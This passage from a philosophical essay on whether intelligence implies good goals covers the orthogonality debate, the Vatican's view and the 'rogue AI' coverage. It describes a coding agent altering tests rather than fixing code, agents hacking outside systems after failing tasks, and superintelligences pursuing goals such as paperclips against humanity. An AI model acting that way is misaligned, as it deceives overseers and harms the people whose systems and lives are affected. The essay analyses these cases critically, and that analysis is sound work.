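3. It concludes from its goal that everyone should be on the drip. The programmers tell it that this is not what they intended and that a design error has probably led it astray.
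4. A reasoner that knew it was fallible would take this as evidence against its conclusion. The machine in the story carries on regardless, as though its conclusions could not be mistaken. Loosemore calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility".
5. The machine therefore knows that it is fallible and acts as though it were not. Loosemore thinks that no coherent intelligent system could tolerate this contradiction.

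Loosemore blames the stories on a picture of AI in which a machine stores its goals as explicit statements and calculates which action satisfies them best. He prefers designs in which many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy most of a large set of weak constraints, so that no single goal statement can override everything else the system knows. He says that nobody has built a machine of the first kind with human-level general ability, whereas about seven billion people are intelligences of the second kind. If someone did build the first kind, he expects that it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself as the second. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the essay, says more cautiously that the redesign would make the machine less unstable and "(probably) safer".

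The choice of design supports Loosemore's argument less than he hopes. Neural networks resemble his preferred kind of system more than the kind he attacks, and a neural network controlled the vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards. He could fairly answer that a vacuum cleaner isn't intelligent enough to be a counterexample. But the seven billion people aren't all reassuring either, since some have understood their victims' protests and carried on harming them.

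The more serious problem is in the fourth step. A reply on the website LessWrong, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, agrees that the doctrine is crazy but denies that Yudkowsky believes it. In his version of the story the machine doesn't have to be certain of anything, and it can correct its beliefs in light of the protests. The protests are good evidence that people don't want the drip, but the machine's goal is to maximise pleasure, and it could be entirely right that the drip is the best way to do that.

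### Knowing without caring

Rob Bensinger's *The genie knows but doesn't care* (2013) had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument. Bensinger imagines asking a superintelligence to fulfil his values and finding himself in a heap of ashes. He argues that a superintelligence would not be too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it, and nobody designed this one to hate him. That leaves the possibility that it understood the wish but had no goal of granting it.

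An obvious response is to give the machine the goal of doing what we mean, since a machine clever enough to be dangerous should be clever enough to follow that instruction. Bensinger replies that the programmers have to write the goal into a "seed AI", an early system that later improves itself, before it is clever enough to know what they mean. They must specify in code what counts as doing what they mean, and they may get it slightly wrong. The later, much more intelligent system could see their mistake, but it would correct it only if its existing goals gave it a reason to. If the programmers did find a way to make it care about their real intentions, they would have solved the problem themselves rather than relying on the machine's intelligence to solve it.

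In the comments on his post, Bensinger adds that experience corrects mistaken beliefs in a way that it doesn't correct unintended goals. A machine with a false belief about its surroundings will find that its plans fail, whereas a machine with an unintended goal may succeed at everything it tries. Another commenter imagines a program that uses Newton's laws to calculate a tennis ball's path so that a racket can hit it back, but one wrong instruction makes the racket always dodge the ball. The program calculates the path correctly, and making the calculation more precise would only make the racket better at dodging.

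A third commenter compares the machine to people who use birth control. They may know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, but this knowledge doesn't oblige them to have any. The comparison isn't exact, because evolution has no intentions. A closer one would be a woman who knows that her parents raised her to be a doctor but becomes a painter. Her choice may be a mistake, but it doesn't show that she misunderstood her parents.

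Bensinger's critics thought he made caring about human intentions seem harder than it is. One pointed out that a machine has to care about many things to work at all, such as having accurate beliefs and making plans that succeed, and asked why caring about what humans mean should be any different. But accurate beliefs are useful to a machine for almost any goal, while doing what people mean is useful to it mainly while it depends on them. Another critic expected developers to train an AI from the start to show people its plans and ask for clarification. Someone replied that the AI might learn only to avoid complaints, and that once it was powerful enough it could do this by preventing people from complaining. This could happen, but the reply gives no reason to think that training would usually turn out this way.

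Bensinger's point about the seed AI also fits current language models less well than the systems he had in mind. Chatbot developers first train a system on an enormous amount of human writing, from which it learns a great deal about what people usually mean, and then train it further to follow instructions. They don't have to define human intentions in code before the system understands anything, because the further training can draw on what it has already learned. That training still has to make the system act on this knowledge, so the distinction between knowing and caring remains, even if caring turns out to be easier to achieve than Bensinger feared.

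Sotala (2015), in *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, takes a middle position on the part of the dispute about knowledge. Hardly any of our concepts can be captured in a short sentence, so teaching a machine to understand human values is part of the general problem of teaching it to understand anything complicated. This supports Hibbard and Loosemore up to a point. A machine that had mastered thousands of other subtle concepts would probably have mastered "happiness" too, and it would be strange if it sincerely thought that we meant people in jars. But we can't infer from this whether it would try to make people happy in the sense we meant.

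### Russell's reply

Russell gave a similar answer in a 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*. He was replying to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, but his argument also applies to Mitchell. Brooks thought a program couldn't be clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the problems it was causing for people. Russell accepts that the program might understand them, but its goals would give it no reason to stop. If the best plan for reaching those goals causes problems for people, then whoever set them left out something that people value. He compares the program to a self-driving car, which can take any address as its destination. Making the car a better driver won't make it refuse addresses divisible by 17.

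This is a good answer to Mitchell's first claim. The climate machine might know exactly what people wanted, and might even use that knowledge to predict how they would try to stop it. The answer is weaker against her second claim, that engineers couldn't insert a goal into a generally intelligent machine the way a passenger enters an address. Russell says that engineers working within the standard model, in which people give the machine a fixed objective, assume that intelligence and goals are independent. Mitchell doubts that anyone could produce general intelligence that way. A self-driving car can't show that she is wrong, because it isn't generally intelligent.

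Russell calls the standard model "bad engineering" and wants researchers to replace it. So he and Mitchell both think something is badly wrong with a machine that pursues a fixed objective whatever the consequences. He blames the design, whereas she thinks the behavior shows that the machine lacks intelligence.

### Instructions and measures

A system can misread something only if it is trying to interpret it, so whether the word "misread" fits these machines depends on their goal. Suppose first that the goal is to carry out an instruction, such as "make people happy", as the speaker intended. A machine that responds by putting people in jars has misunderstood the instruction and failed by its own standard. Loosemore's argument is convincing in this case, because a good reasoner would treat the speaker's protests as evidence of a mistake and reconsider.

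Suppose the machine's behaviour depends on a measure that its makers built in or trained, such as the output of a recogniser. The makers hoped the measure would match what they meant, but it doesn't. The machine hasn't misread anything. It could accurately explain what its makers wanted and why the measure fails to capture it, and still go on raising the measure. A critic who says that it lacks understanding would have to hold that nobody fully understands an intention without being motivated by it. That is hard to believe of people, since a swindler has to understand very well what his victims want. A critic might instead say that an intelligent machine would examine the measure and see that it wasn't worth pursuing, but that criticises the machine's judgement of its goals, not its grasp of what anyone meant.

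So the argument from understanding works only against a system that cannot tell what people meant, not against one that can tell but doesn't act on it. Even where it works, it shows only that the system lacks one kind of understanding. A brilliant mathematician may be hopeless at guessing what his colleagues want, and we don't usually conclude that he isn't intelligent. But Mitchell is right that a machine that really couldn't tell what a simple request meant would not deserve to be described as surpassing people in every field.

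The coding agent in Case B, which altered the tests instead of repairing the program, could be either kind of system. It may not understand why programmers write tests. If it takes "make the program pass its tests" to mean changing results from "fail" to "pass" by any available means, it has misunderstood its instruction, and Mitchell's criticism applies. In that case it resembles the vacuum cleaner that drove backwards, except that it works with language and so could be expected to understand the instruction better.

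Alternatively, the agent may know that the programmer wants a working program. If its training rewarded passing tests, and altering the tests sometimes earned the reward, it may now tend to alter them even though it knows what the programmer wants. Calling this a failure of understanding would mislead the developers, who might explain the purpose of tests more clearly to the agent when they needed to change what its training rewarded.

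The altered tests are the same in both cases, so the developers need other evidence. They could ask the agent, in a separate conversation, whether a programmer who gave this instruction would be content with altered tests. If it reliably says no and alters them anyway, ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Researchers have run experiments of this general kind on present AI systems. The agent might still have the knowledge but fail to use it while working on the code, much as a person who knows a rule of grammar can break it when writing in a hurry. The developers could check for this by reminding the agent of the programmer's purpose just before it starts work. If the reminder leads it to repair the program, it had probably overlooked something it knew. If it still alters the tests, it is much harder to blame a lack of understanding.

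## The view that intelligence includes judging which goals are worth having

Some critics count reflective intelligence, the ability to examine and revise one's goals as well as the means to them, as part of intelligence. They argue that an intelligent agent would ask whether its goal was worth pursuing and give it up if it wasn't. They would therefore say that the coding agent in Case B lacks intelligence even if it knows exactly what the programmer wants when it alters the tests. Their criticism applies to wicked goals as well as to goals that are false in the sense of misguided, so it covers the fraudulent chatbot in Case A, even though the chatbot does just what its makers intended.

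### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle distinguishes cleverness from practical wisdom, both of which we might call intelligence. Cleverness is the ability to do whatever leads to a chosen aim. It deserves praise if the aim is noble, but is "mere smartness" if the aim is bad. Practical wisdom, which some translators call prudence, requires both cleverness and a good aim. Aristotle also says that it is about what is just, noble and good for human beings.

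By Aristotle's account, a villain who chooses effective means to a bad end is clever but lacks practical wisdom. Someone who holds the instrumental view can therefore accept this account and add that "intelligence" is our word for cleverness. Allen and Wallach make much the same distinction in *Wise machines?* (2011), where they write that "intelligence alone does not ensure wisdom" and give psychopaths as one example.

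Aristotle also asks what use practical wisdom is. Knowing which things are healthy doesn't make anyone healthier, and if virtue is a matter of character, knowing which actions are good may not make anyone better at doing them. People who expect a machine's goals to improve as it learns more also have to explain how the knowledge would change what the machine pursues.

### Two meanings of "intelligence" in one argument

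Müller and Cannon appeal to the human ability to reflect on goals in order to attack a well-known argument that AI could lead to human extinction. That argument has two premises. One is the orthogonality thesis. The other, the "singularity claim", is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. If both are true, a machine that nobody can control might pursue a goal that conflicts with our survival. In outline, their objection is this:

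1. The singularity claim is plausible only if "intelligence" means general intelligence, which is the kind that people have.
2. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them.
3. The orthogonality thesis is therefore plausible only if "intelligence" means something narrower, namely instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.
4. An argument is invalid if a key word changes its meaning from one premise to another.
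5. So the argument for extinction risk is invalid if "intelligence" has two meanings, and has at least one false premise if it has only one.

The argument still fails, they say, if we treat instrumental intelligence as a part of general intelligence, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for that part.

Müller and Cannon's evidence that general intelligence includes reflecting on goals is that people do it. Someone raised to count grains of sand could think about this goal and drop it. Müller and Cannon consider four ways a superintelligence might still keep a bizarre goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able to but never do so. It might reflect without ever revising them, or revise them but fail to act on the new ones. They think all four conflict with what we know about people, who sometimes reflect, change their goals and act accordingly.

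Müller and Cannon think an uncontrollable machine would need general intelligence because existing game-playing programs, however brilliant, contain no knowledge of the rest of the world. They discuss AI researcher Steve Omohundro's scenario of a computer whose goal is to play the best possible chess. It works out that it would do better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity, and it might even conclude that killing everyone was the safest way to win. To reach these conclusions, it has to look beyond the "frame" of the chessboard and work out what else is relevant. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow his orders, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They see no reason why a machine that can widen its view as the general does should stop before considering whether its goal is worth pursuing.

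Working out what is relevant is hard. Allen and Wallach give the example of someone planning a trip to Mars, who seems to have no reason to think about camels until the question of saving water comes up. They also retell the neurologist Antonio Damasio's story of a patient with damage to the parts of the brain that process emotion. The patient had above-average intelligence, but when Damasio offered him two dates for an appointment, he deliberated for several minutes without deciding, then accepted the one Damasio picked. The story suggests that an agent can't plan well unless some things matter to it more than others. However, they need not be the right things, since a swindler with firm priorities can make such decisions too.

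### The Go-playing machine

Müller and Cannon illustrate their argument with an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level. People who worry about AI suppose that such a machine might decide to rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or to kill everyone because this would improve its chances of winning, but not that it might conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to suppose that the machine can have the first kind of thought but not the second.

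The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a thought can be "accessible" in two senses. It is weakly accessible to a machine that can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything that people can, so all of Müller and Cannon's examples are weakly accessible to it. But greater intelligence makes false conclusions harder to reach, such as the conclusion that the moon is made of green cheese.

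Häggström applies this to the statement that killing everyone has negative utility, all else being equal. For a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If the number of wins stays the same, killing everyone has zero utility, so the statement is false by the machine's standard and it correctly rejects it. We could instead define negative utility as more violations of the Ten Commandments, or as less pleasure and more suffering. The machine could then agree that the statement was true and still kill everyone, because it doesn't care about the commandments or about suffering.

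He also responds to the four ways of keeping a bizarre goal. He argues that a superintelligence must be able to reflect on its goals, because people can. It must also act on any goals it adopts, because researchers use "goals" to mean the things a system acts to achieve. He thinks how often it would reflect is an open question and may depend on its design. His main claim is that reflection would rarely change its final goal, for much the same reason that Gandhi would refuse the pill. A paperclip maximiser would judge any new goal by how many paperclips it led to.

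The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above this narrow standard. Häggström answered that if it did, its real goal would not have been to maximise paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. He allows some exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it came across unless the maximiser switched to preserving ecosystems, and promise to maintain a mountain-sized heap of paperclips if it agreed. The maximiser would then adopt the new goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

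Häggström suggests that people may revise their goals so readily because they are confused about what they want, whereas the machine is clear about its own goal. He says that one of the closest human approximations to the machine's dedication is a heroin addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for the next dose. This comparison does little to support his suggestion, because few people would choose the addict as an example of clear insight into one's own goals, and many would say that he shows how a single desire can stop someone from thinking properly about the others.

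Häggström nevertheless has the better case on the singularity claim. The chess computer that secures its electricity supply considers a wider range of means, but it judges all of them by whether they help it to win. Müller and Cannon's general also keeps her goal when she gives up the battle to win the war, and she can do this without asking whether the war is just. So a machine could be hard to control without doubting its goal. Müller and Cannon themselves grant that a purely instrumental superintelligence is possible, and that highly capable instrumental AI could cause significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

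The two sides are more evenly matched on the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon are right that a machine that surpassed people in virtually every field could reflect on its goals, and Häggström is right that this ability doesn't guarantee better ones. But his explanation of why goals would survive reflection assumes that the machine has a single final goal, by which it judges every alternative. People usually have several goals that conflict. Someone whose marriage is suffering because of their job may end up wanting something different from both. A machine with many goals and no supreme one might change in similar ways, and neither side shows which goals it would end up with. Häggström reports Armstrong's suggestion that a reflective machine might settle only on goals from a limited set. Developers would then have less freedom to choose its goals than the orthogonality thesis implies,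 but they could still try to give it an initial goal close to a good one in that set.

*On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers*, a post on the website LessWrong, goes further and argues that a machine that is as good as possible at making paperclips can't question its goal, so it lacks doubt and self-reflection and is really a set of specialised programs. In the comments, a defender of the post predicts that an army of such machines would lose to an army of generally intelligent robots, which could understand the whole situation. If this were true, even someone with the instrumental view would have to count reflection on goals as part of intelligence, because machines without it would be worse at reaching their goals. But Häggström's distinction between considering a thought and accepting it suggests that the machine need not have this weakness. A paperclip maximiser could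 read every book on ethics, understand the arguments against its goal and use what it learned to predict what its enemies would do. Another commenter points out that most people would call a machine generally intelligent if it could solve many kinds of problems in many environments, even if it couldn't question its final goals.

### The argument from moral knowledge

Müller and Cannon consider whether someone could save the orthogonality thesis by claiming that any goal is as good as any other. They imagine a person who takes this line adding that we can't even discuss whose ethics is better. Häggström calls this a straw man. He doubts that there are objective moral facts, and yet he argues about ethics almost daily. But his answer about the Go machine does depend on interpreting "better" by the machine's own standard. If some goals are better than others whatever anyone wants, a superintelligence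 might discover this and change its goals. The argument has the following steps:

1. There are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks or wants.
2. A sufficiently intelligent being would learn them.
3. Learning them would give it some motivation to act on them.
4. This motivation would outweigh any conflicting goals.
5. So a sufficiently intelligent being would act morally.

Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral facts. Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. Häggström uses the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" for the combination of claims implying that a superintelligence would have to act on an objective morality. He is sceptical of it but admits that, if true, it would defeat most of his reasoning. In particular, his answer to Lindenfors assumes that a machine could have the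 stable final goal of making paperclips, which is part of what he is trying to defend.

A supporter of the argument might compare morality with mathematics. A machine that could take over the world would have to know calculus, and we don't discover the truths of calculus by observation. Perhaps the machine would discover abstract truths about what is worth doing in the same way. But a machine with false beliefs about calculus will contradict itself or make plans that fail, whereas a machine with false moral beliefs could be consistent and successful. Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays raises a similar problem. A supporter could say that a fully rational being would lose this indifference. But Parfit stipulates that the man has no false beliefs about pain, time or himself, so we can't expect more information to cure him.

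Opponents reject different steps. A moral anti-realist denies that there are moral facts to learn, but can still think that knowledge often improves people's values. For example, someone who vividly imagines life as a slave may turn against slavery, but this probably depends on sympathies they already have and a machine might lack. A Humean about motivation can accept that the machine would learn the moral facts, but denies that learning them would be enough to motivate it. Bostrom's own replies don't rely on Hume. He argues that the machine need not learn the moral facts, and that other motives could outweigh any moral motivation it had.

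Müller and Cannon reply that if defenders of the extinction-risk argument assume a machine could know what is right and not be moved by it, they have to justify that assumption, and they no longer need the orthogonality thesis. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), thinks the thesis was always about this possibility and doesn't claim that intelligence is independent of moral reasoning. A superintelligence might be the best in the world at writing ethics papers and still have no final goal besides making paperclips.

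Dung then considers whether moral internalism could close the gap. He cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics (the study of what morality is) accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% towards the opposite view. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% of these specialists would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower. Many internalists also hold only a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

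His main objection applies even to the strong form of internalism. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent ethical advice but never feel the slightest inclination to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, only that she sincerely judges that she ought to do what she recommends. Perhaps she uses "ought" only to report what other people would say, or doesn't fully grasp what the word means. She fails to make a genuine moral judgement because her words lack the right connection to her motives, which has nothing to do with how intelligent she is. If a superintelligence says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that it isn't making a sincere moral judgement, not that it will stop.

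A critic could answer that a machine without genuine moral judgement is missing something important and so isn't fully intelligent. This is a possible use of the word, but it makes having the right motives part of what "intelligent" means. Skill in science, strategy and persuasion would then not be enough to show that a machine was intelligent, because we would also have to check its motives. And defining intelligence so that no wicked machine has it doesn't support the prediction that very capable machines will turn out to be good.

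The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, offers evidence that bears more directly on the prediction. Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally may depend on each other, citing cognitive deficits in psychopaths. If he is right, developers may find it hard to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its general ability to solve problems. Dung replies that this sensitivity would give the machine moral abilities rather than moral goals. That reply is inadequate if responding to what matters morally includes caring about it. But Railton doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral, so the orthogonality thesis could still be true even if he is right about how abilities usually develop.

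Dung also has to explain why people seem to revise their final goals if a superintelligence would not. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This would keep people comparable to machines, but it treats friendship, justice and art as mere means to biological ends. Hunger strikers also seem to put a cause above food. More convincingly, he suggests that human goals may be open to reasoning in a way that the goals of many AI systems are not, because developers train these systems to maximise a reward that the developers specify. A system can learn to play a video game very well under almost any scoring rule, including one that it can exploit by moving in circles forever. Dung leaves open whether developers could use an equally wide range of rewards to train a system to handle complicated real-world tasks.

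Even if the argument from moral knowledge succeeded, it would not show that a superintelligence would be safe for us. Häggström describes a possibility that Bostrom raised, in which the correct morality requires everyone to maximise pleasure and minimise suffering. A superintelligence that acted on this morality might convert all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom suggested reserving the Milky Way for humans and animals and using the rest of the accessible universe, about a hundred billion galaxies, to maximise pleasure. But a machine bound to do whatever was morally best might not agree to this compromise.

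### Intelligence, truth and goodness in Catholic teaching

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) ties intelligence to truth and goodness much more closely than Müller and Cannon do. It follows the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas in describing two aspects of human intelligence: intellect, which grasps truths directly, and reason, which works towards them step by step. On this view, intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, and develops through experience and relationships. It is also oriented "toward the True and the Good", and people exercise it when they listen to their conscience and look for the good that is possible in a situation.

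The Vatican says that people who call a machine intelligent usually mean only that it performs certain intellectual tasks. Under the Turing test, for example, a machine is intelligent if a person can't distinguish its behaviour from a human's, regardless of how the machine produces it. The Vatican concludes that AI can perform tasks but cannot think. It quotes Pope Francis's remark that the word "intelligence" can mislead people about AI, and it prefers to regard AI as a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it.

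This account denies full intelligence to machines whatever their goals. A program that detects cancer and a program that empties bank accounts both lack a body, a conscience and a relationship with truth and goodness, so the account gives no reason to call the fraudulent program less intelligent. Its premises about God will persuade only believers, but it also has secular premises, such as that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". The word "currently" suggests that better machines could make this premise false.

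Francis's successor, Leo XIV, has since issued an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, on AI. According to the Vatican's bulletin of 25 May, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), it concerns "safeguarding the human person in the time of Artificial Intelligence". Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of workers. In his address at the presentation, Leo XIV (2026) said that AI must be "disarmed", meaning that people must free it from the kinds of thinking that turn it into an instrument of domination, exclusion and death. He compared AI to nuclear energy, which must serve everyone, and said that decisions about technology must never be separate from conscience and responsibility. These remarks concern what people do with AI, and he could make the same demands whether or not a machine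 counts as intelligent.

### The fraudulent chatbot and the people who built it

The chatbot in Case A is clever in Aristotle's sense if it is good at persuading people to hand over their savings, but it has no practical wisdom, because its aim is bad. Whether it has reflective intelligence depends on what else it can do. If the gang built it on a large language model, it could probably write a competent essay on why fraud is wrong, and perhaps apply those arguments to its own instructions. A critic who requires only the ability to examine goals might then have to call it intelligent.

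If the chatbot can instead do nothing except find new ways to defraud people, the critic can reasonably say that it lacks reflective intelligence. But a chatbot that helps pensioners claim unpaid benefits lacks it too if it is equally unable to question what it does. The critic has found a limit on the machine's abilities that would exist however good its goal was.

If the critic thinks the wicked goal itself makes the chatbot less intelligent, the same should apply to the gang. Its members chose their victims, planned the fraud and got the software to work. Most of us would call them intelligent, and Aristotle would at least call them clever. The Vatican describes the capacity for intellectual understanding as part of human nature "whether exercised well or poorly", which implies that the criminals have this capacity and are misusing it. It also calls passing off AI as a person for fraudulent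 purposes a grave ethical violation, a judgement on what the gang did that doesn't require thinking the gang is stupid.

The critic might distinguish the two cases by saying that criminals can reconsider their goals, even if they don't, whereas the chatbot can't. Some criminals do give up crime. But this again makes the difference depend on ability rather than on the goal, and some people may also lack the ability. A commenter on the LessWrong post asks whether psychopaths' real problem is that they aren't smart enough to know that other people don't want to be in pain. That seems unlikely. Even if Railton is right that psychopaths have cognitive deficits, many ordinary swindlers are not psychopaths and may be kind to their families while fully understanding what they are doing to strangers.

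Supporters of the argument from moral knowledge answer instead that clever criminals show only that wickedness is compatible with human levels of intelligence. A being far more intelligent than any human might see that fraud was not worth committing, just as it might settle other questions on which clever people now disagree. This may be true, but the chatbot in Case A is not that intelligent, so the example of clever criminals still counts against calling it unintelligent because of its goal.

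A critic could avoid the inconsistency by counting wisdom as part of intelligence for both people and machines, as Sternberg does for people. The gang and its chatbot would then both be less intelligent than if they had better goals. But the police would need to know how well the gang could plan and how convincing the chatbot was, and they couldn't learn either from a score that fell whenever the goals were bad.

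## The view that such systems are tools or weapons

Some writers would rather not call the fraudulent chatbot in Case A an intelligent agent, because that can make it sound as if the machine had acted by itself. They prefer plainer names, such as "tool", "faulty tool" and "weapon", which remind us of the people who build and use the machine.

Different writers have made this proposal for different reasons. Some think that machines have no goals of their own, some think that machines aren't intelligent, and some mainly object that companies escape blame when journalists describe software as if it had a mind. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

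### Machines that don't want anything

In *Machines Think but Don't Want, and Hence Aren't Dangerous* (2015), the social psychologist Roy Baumeister describes a computer as a tool people make to extend their own minds. He argues that living things care about what happens because they have to stay alive. A computer isn't alive and didn't evolve, so it cares about nothing, not even its own survival. It therefore isn't dangerous in the way a snake or a hired killer is, and it can't be malicious.

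Baumeister allows one exception, which is that a machine could become a threat if it turned into an independent agent, "a tool rebelling against its user's wishes". He thinks this would require something like free will. The machine would have to reprogram itself flexibly, in ways nobody had planned. He doesn't see where the motive would come from, because people make choices to get what they need and want, and a computer doesn't want anything.

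Another contributor to the same 2015 Edge collection compares AI to a powerful and versatile screwdriver, which nobody worries will overthrow its owner. On this view, we worry about AI because we imagine a faster version of ourselves, and so we credit it with the desires to win and dominate that natural selection gave us. A program that diagnoses diseases does so because we want it to and build it that way, not because it wants to. The writer concludes that AI is no more threatening in itself than a nuclear bomb, and that we should fear only the people who make and use such tools.

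Both essays are persuasive about malice, since anyone who predicts that machines will resent us has to explain where the resentment would come from. But a machine can act against its user's wishes without malice or free will. The coding agent in Case B does this when it alters the tests, perhaps only because its training rewarded passing tests. The Edge contributor also asks why an AI would want to take over the world. An AI might need the resources for some other goal, as Omohundro's chess computer needs electricity.

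Neither essay rules out intelligent machines. Baumeister's title grants that machines think, and the screwdriver essay allows that they might one day replicate our intelligence, though people would still have to give it direction. Bostrom could accept most of this, since he also separates intelligence from goals. A reader could agree with both essays and call the fraudulent chatbot an intelligent tool.

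### When a tool stops being a tool

Bruiger takes the idea of a machine with its own goals more seriously. He says an organism maintains and reproduces itself, whereas a tool makes something useful to somebody else. So far, AI systems express only the priorities of their programmers. He therefore thinks the plan to give an AI human values is trivial if the AI is a tool, because it already reflects its programmer's values. The plan is contradictory if the AI is truly autonomous, because it will have values of its own, and people could influence them only as parents influence children or breeders influence animals.

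Bruiger therefore doubts that an "autonomous tool" is possible. People want a machine that surpasses human abilities and needs no supervision but stays under control. He suspects no machine can have all the abilities they want without becoming uncontrollable. He grants that there may be some room between a very capable tool and a fully autonomous agent, but expects it to be narrow. He recommends building only tools that do not modify or reproduce themselves, and warns that a self-modifying program might stop being a tool without anyone noticing.

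Much of this depends on what "autonomous" means. For Bruiger, an autonomous machine has priorities of its own, so it is hardly surprising that such machines are difficult to control. An autopilot isn't autonomous in this sense. It can fly for hours without instructions, but it has no priorities of its own and hands over control when the pilot switches it off. We still need to know whether machines that work unsupervised will tend to acquire their own priorities, and Bruiger's definitions don't settle that. But unlike the comparison with a screwdriver, his account allows that a machine can stop being a tool, and he thinks engineers should take care to prevent this.

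### Dangerous without being intelligent

In *The Myth of AI, The Future of Human Intelligence*, the philosopher Robert Hanna (2026) goes further and calls the term "artificial intelligence" an oxymoron. He points out that nuclear and biological weapons could kill everyone although they aren't intelligent. So the fact that a machine is dangerous doesn't show that it is intelligent, and people can take the danger seriously without believing in machine intelligence.

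This is a good reply to anyone who treats warnings about AI as proof of how clever it is. It is weaker against the claim that the chatbot in Case A is intelligent, because nobody bases that claim only on the damage the chatbot does. Unlike a bomb, the chatbot adjusts its tone to each victim and answers their doubts. To explain how it gets the money, we have to mention abilities that we would call intelligent in a person.

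Hanna needs other arguments to show that the chatbot lacks intelligence, and he lists ten. One is that intelligence requires a living body, which a digital computer doesn't have. Another is that a person can improve the quality of the information they receive, for example by turning falsehood into truth, but a computer can't. A third concerns the halting problem, the task of determining whether any given program will ever stop running. No computer can do this for every program, but Hanna says people can perform such tasks.

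Hanna's arguments are weaker than he thinks. His opponents deny that intelligence requires a living body, so he can't assume it. Nobody has shown that people can solve the halting problem for every program. He also concludes only that machines can't be intelligent "in the sense in which we're intelligent", which leaves open whether they could be intelligent in some other sense. Like the Vatican's account, his arguments apply to every digital machine, whatever its goal.

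Hanna thinks machines can be dangerous even though they are tools. He fears that the companies that control them will misuse them, and that people who believe in machine intelligence will let computers run drones and missiles. He also thinks relying on chatbots weakens our ability to think for ourselves, and he wants a ban on chatbot technology and on all giant AI experiments.

Simon Thorne, in *Why the most dangerous AI may be the one we trust too much*, gives two examples of AI that is dangerous without being superintelligent. In August 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said that its forces were using more than 70 AI and computer vision systems to strike targets. Some can lock onto a target so that a drone finishes its attack even after jamming cuts the link to its operator. In the second example, from a CNN investigation, a US analyst used a chatbot to assess intelligence about a Chinese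 ship during the war with Iran in spring 2026. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when an official found the mistake.

The drone is a weapon, however much of the attack its software controls. Nobody used the chatbot to cause harm, so it is not a weapon, and "faulty tool" describes it better. But that name leaves out the analyst, who trusted the chatbot's mistake and used AI again to turn it into an official-looking report.

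### The argument over "rogue"

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Reports of other incidents followed, and many headlines said AI had "gone rogue". Several writers objected to the phrase.

Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, says that "rogue" implies that a machine independently decided to do something prohibited. He was writing about incidents in which OpenAI's agents, after failing to complete their tasks, got into outside databases, including some belonging to the Australian and US governments. He saw no sign that OpenAI had forbidden the agents to hack, though it could have, and he thinks that calling them rogue gives the company a way to avoid its responsibility.

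Higgins's evidence that OpenAI hadn't forbidden hacking is weak. He cites a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was reviewing its agents' use of the internet. Altman didn't say in the post what the agents were allowed to do. But Higgins can hold the company responsible without this evidence, because OpenAI either didn't forbid hacking when it should have, or ran agents that it couldn't make obey the rule.

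In *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* (2026), a column for the Columbia Journalism Review, Anika Collier Navaroli compares the agents to a child in her family who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi. The child knew from an earlier holiday that the password required only a last name and a room number. Nobody would say the child had "escaped containment" or attained superintelligence. Navaroli also reports that the Associated Press warned journalists in September that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". The agency advised them to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect.

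Navaroli's comparison shows that a surprising act of cleverness need not be sinister or superhuman, but it doesn't show that the agents lack intelligence or goals. The child in her comparison has both, since she describes the child as having good pattern recognition and a lot of motivation. The advice from the Associated Press is useful whatever we think about machine minds, but some researchers would dispute its philosophical claim that AI systems don't understand.

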